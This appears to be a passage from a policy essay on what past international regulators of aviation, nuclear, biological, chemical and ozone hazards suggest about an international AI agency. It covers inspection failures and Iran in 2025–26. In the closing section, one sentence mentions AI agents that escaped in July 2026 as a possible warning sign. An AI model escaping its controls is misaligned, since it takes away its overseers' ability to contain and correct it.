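| Civil aviation (ICAO), 1944 | Expected growth of air travel after the war | Safe flights across borders | Five weeks of talks; in force 1947 | US and Britain agreed on safety, not on routes; Soviet Union stayed out until 1970 | Set standards; audit states (from 1999) |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Atomic bombing of Japan | Shared atomic energy | Failed in six months | US proposed it; Soviet Union refused | Would have managed dangerous plants and punished violators |
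| IAEA, 1957 | Nuclear arms race | Help with peaceful nuclear technology | Four years | US proposed it; Soviet Union opposed it at first | Inspect material placed under its safeguards |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Cuban missile crisis; French and Chinese bombs | Peaceful technology; a promise of disarmament talks | About ten years from Ireland's first proposal | US and Soviet Union agreed | IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in states without the bomb |
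| Biological weapons, 1972 | US gave up its own in 1969 | Rivals gave up the same weapons | About three years | Agreed | None |
| Ozone layer, 1987 | Scientific warnings; hole over Antarctica | Continued trade; later, money for poorer states | Nine months of talks | US pushed for it; Europe hesitated | Binding limits; states report their own figures |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | Gas attacks in the Iran–Iraq war | Freer trade in chemicals; help if attacked | Twelve years of talks; over four more to take effect | US and Russia agreed to destroy their stocks | Routine and short-notice inspections |

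### The plan that failed in 1946

Ten months after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American financier Bernard Baruch told a UN commission that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that threatened world security and license or inspect the rest. The proposal failed even though the bombings had shown the danger, so a frightening demonstration is not enough to create a regulator.

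Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how the American offer changed before it reached the UN. An earlier draft would have spread the authority's plants among several countries, so that none would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed. Baruch's version would have abolished the UN veto on atomic matters and punished violators swiftly, possibly with atomic attack. It would also have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, when the United States had given up very little.

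Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. States would destroy all atomic bombs within three months, and the veto would stay. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. By then both superpowers were negotiating mostly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning any of several causes could have produced it.

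Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to one of them, Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Anyone drafting an AI treaty should therefore worry about the order of concessions. If the treaty began with a census of Chinese data centres while American companies kept training models, Beijing would probably respond as Moscow did.

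### Technology in exchange for inspection

In December 1953, President Eisenhower made a more modest offer to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accepted inspection. The IAEA is still based on that exchange. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* calls it "an incredible feat" that governments took only four years to agree.

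The new IAEA had little to do. In *Looking back*, David Fischer, who worked there from the beginning, lists its four intended tasks: reduce the superpowers' stocks of bomb material, distribute that material for peaceful use, apply safeguards to it, and act as a clearing house for nuclear knowledge. He found that by 1957 the agency was unlikely to carry out any of them soon. The superpowers kept their stocks, nuclear material was plentiful, and scientists had revealed most of the secrets at a UN conference in 1955. The United States also supplied other countries under its own safeguards. The IAEA made its first inspection in 1962, 17 years after Hiroshima, at a small reactor in Norway.

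The International Atomic Energy Agency gained ground when American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China did so in 1964, and neither superpower wanted more countries to follow. In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, while the five that had tested a bomb kept their weapons and promised to negotiate on disarmament.

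The NPT was easier for the superpowers to accept because it mainly restrained other countries. A similar AI treaty would let the United States and China keep training frontier models while barring other countries from doing so. Both governments might well like that, but it would leave the most capable models unregulated.

Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, rejects the popular story that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she points out that several early participants thought the spread could not be stopped, and that Eisenhower also wanted to legitimise nuclear power and claim leadership of the field. States adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not the most reliable ones.

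Iraq exposed the weakness of those controls. Inspectors had focused on the material Iraq declared and discovered its secret weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. NTI (2021), an American nonprofit, traces the demand for stronger inspections to that failure. The result was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. It is voluntary, but at the end of 2024 it was in force alongside full safeguards in 137 states, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

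Fischer writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that governments with advanced nuclear industries "tended to keep the IAEA at a distance" when all was well and accepted a larger role for it when things went badly. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led them to accept a larger IAEA role in nuclear safety, just as Iraq led them to accept a larger one in inspections.

### Aviation: standards first, audits fifty years later

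Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that aviation may be the next best comparison after nuclear energy. Governments at the 1944 Chicago conference were preparing for a boom in air travel rather than reacting to a disaster. Britain wanted an international authority to share out routes and flights. Australia and New Zealand went further and proposed international ownership of the main routes. The United States, which had most of the world's transport aircraft, preferred competition.

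The conference therefore left routes to later deals between pairs of countries and gave ICAO the technical work. The technical work was much easier to agree on, because a pilot who lands abroad needs to understand the runway lights and the controller. A country that ignores the common rules mostly harms its own airlines.

The United States began its own assessments of foreign aviation safety regulators in 1992, after a series of accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did not begin compulsory audits of national regulators until 1999, and it still cannot ground an airline.

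The United States took a position in 1944 that resembles its present one on AI. It had the largest lead in aviation and accepted common standards, but refused to let an international body decide how much its companies could do. Common tests for AI models could develop in the same way as those standards, with audits perhaps coming later. Limits on training are more like the British plan for routes, and the leading country would give up more by accepting them.

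### Germs and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, but it provided for no inspectors. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the Soviet Union signed the treaty, then ran a secret programme called Biopreparat from 1973 to 1991. The programme employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox. Other governments learned its extent from two scientists who defected, the first in 1989.

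States then tried to add inspections to the convention. Experts began studying the options in 1991, and ten years later the United States rejected the draft protocol. According to Wasil and colleagues, it objected that cheats could still hide work in undeclared laboratories and that inspectors might learn companies' secrets. These objections are hard to satisfy together, since stricter inspections would expose more secrets. An AI inspectorate would face the same dilemma. The convention's support office has three full-time staff.

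Industry helped design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Trade associations advised the negotiators, and companies let officials rehearse inspections at their plants. The resulting rules allow a plant to protect confidential information unrelated to the treaty. The treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, so American manufacturers had a commercial reason to lobby the Senate to ratify it.

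Members can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator with as little as 12 hours' notice. The accused state cannot refuse, although three-quarters of the Executive Council can stop the visit. On paper this is a stronger power than most proposals would give an AI agency, but no member used it in the treaty's first 25 years. An accusation that proves wrong is embarrassing, and the accused state can retaliate with its own accusation.

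The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for involving AI companies, but its ban cost chemical companies little because they wanted to sell fertiliser and plastics, not nerve gas. Frontier AI developers are in a very different position because the agency would want to limit their main product.

### Failure to detect and failure to act

Inspectors can fail to find a violation, or they can find it and see governments do nothing effective about it.

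| Case | Who exposed it | What other states did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, 1973–1991 | Defectors | Pressed Moscow, mostly in private |
| Iraq's nuclear programme, before 1991 | Inspectors, after Iraq had lost a war | Dismantled it |
| Iran's nuclear programme, 2002 | An opposition group; inspectors then confirmed it | Imposed sanctions and negotiated limits |
| Syria's chemical weapons, after 2013 | International investigators | Suspended its rights in the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate; Russia blocked stronger measures |
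| Alleged Russian chemical attacks in Ukraine, 2024 | The US government | The United States imposed sanctions; the OPCW opened no official inspection |

Inspectors missed the programmes in Iraq and Iran because they lacked information about hidden sites. Better access, satellites and whistleblowers can help inspectors find such sites. The failure in Syria was political. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed that Syria should give up its chemical weapons, and the OPCW supervised the destruction of the stocks Syria declared. The Syrian government went on using chemical weapons, and the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. By then Russia was protecting Syria, its ally, in the UN Security Council, and more inspections would not have changed Russia's vote.

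*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) concludes from these cases that enforcement depends heavily on the great powers. A great power can also end inspections of itself, as Russia did under the New START nuclear treaty. It stopped American inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the following year, citing Western support for Ukraine. An AI agency that accused the United States or China could face a veto too.

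Iran shows both kinds of failure. After the discoveries of 2002, sanctions led to a 2015 agreement that limited its nuclear programme and allowed extensive inspections. According to the IAEA, Iran was still complying when the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran then gradually reduced its compliance.

On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, the Bushehr power plant was the only declared site they had returned to during the reporting period. The agency could no longer account for an estimated 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

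The situation had not improved by November. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but never let inspectors see. Six days later, Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran argues that the attacks have made normal inspections "legally untenable". Other governments may conclude that admitting inspectors does not protect a site from bombing, which is a problem for any AI treaty that threatens to destroy data centres.

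In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage still supports such an agency but notes that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings. Governments agreed on how much uranium Iran had enriched but disagreed about whether it had decided to build a bomb, which Brundage calls the "last mile" problem. Inspectors at an AI company might similarly count every chip and still miss a decision to switch off a safety feature.

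The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that governments would have time to respond. Brundage thinks the equivalent warning time for some dangerous changes to an AI system could be hours or less, though nobody knows. Wasil expects any AI agreement to weaken eventually and would judge it by the years of safety research it allowed. The Iran deal achieved something by that measure, but its collapse shows how one election can shorten the time available.

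### Four conditions and AI in 2026

These cases are too few to prove what a regulator needs, and people remember them partly because governments got as far as a treaty or a famous failure. Many other ideas were probably dropped inside a ministry and left no record. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch episode is a single observation, which one large shock could have changed. They also note that states controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead AI development. Aviation and ozone are closer to AI in this respect, because businesses flew the aircraft and made the ozone-depleting chemicals. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, would rather regulate AI sector by sector.

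Four conditions recur among earlier international regulators: a shared fear, a benefit for joining, something physical to control, and agreement between the leading powers. The 1946 Baruch Plan for atomic energy arguably met the first three, but it failed because the leading powers did not agree. They did agree on the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory, and the treaty had no inspectors.

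Governments share some fear of AI, although the American government does not accept that the danger justifies international control. Nuclear history suggests that governments do not need to agree fully, since the superpowers feared each other as well as nuclear weapons.

The United States and China already offer models, chips or training to their partners, so countries can get the benefits of joining an international AI body without accepting inspection. The IAEA had the same problem in its early years, when countries could get reactors directly from the United States. It became useful after supplier countries let it take over the safeguards they had been running themselves. The United States could likewise hand its existing checks on chips in foreign data centres to an international agency. These checks would apply to importers first and not to the biggest American data centres, much as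 early nuclear safeguards applied to importers before suppliers.

AI development also depends on physical assets that a regulator can control. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that a nuclear-style structure may suit AI that poses serious risks, needs substantial resources and depends on physical assets that an agency can monitor. Frontier training fits that description today. Brundage considers chip supply chains easier to monitor than nuclear ones. But as compute requirements fall, training will depend less on resources that an agency can monitor.

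Agreement between the leading powers is missing. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) found no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA, and the American position has hardened since. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is a start, but in the nuclear case a similar step, the superpowers' 1963 crisis hotline, came five years before the NPT. The superpowers also shared an interest in restraining other countries, whereas an AI agreement would have to restrain the two leaders themselves. The chemical weapons treaty did restrain the leading powers, but only after both superpowers had come to regard the weapons as dispensable.

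### Does it take a disaster?

Chesterman and Hall argue that building guardrails before a disaster is almost always cheaper than repairing the damage afterwards, but they name no historical cases. A cheaper policy can still be politically impossible. Fischer's account of the IAEA suggests that governments usually wait for something to go wrong before acting.

Some international rules came about without a catastrophe. Aviation standards did, although they also required little of the leading powers. States banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, before anyone had stationed them there. No army had come to depend on these weapons, and the same was true of blinding lasers when states banned them.

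The ozone treaty is a stronger example because it restricted a profitable industry. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in May 1985. Governments signed the treaty, the Montreal Protocol, 28 months later, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

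The AI agents that escaped in July 2026 may be a sign of that kind. Only five months have passed, so the absence of a treaty does not yet show that governments will ignore it. But CFC makers were already working on substitutes, and the largest, DuPont, accepted international limits in 1986, whereas frontier developers have no substitute to sell. CFCs were also easier to regulate because anyone with the right instruments can measure them in the air, while an illegal training run leaves no such trace. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China without entering a factory.

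The Montreal Protocol's method of tightening its limits would be easier to apply to AI. The original treaty only halved the use of the main CFCs, which made it easier to sign. It also let members speed up the cuts for chemicals already on its list, by a vote if necessary, without sending a new treaty to every parliament. Within three years they had agreed to phase out the main CFCs. An AI treaty with a similar clause could begin by having members declare their large data centres and by setting a high limit on training, then lower it by vote.
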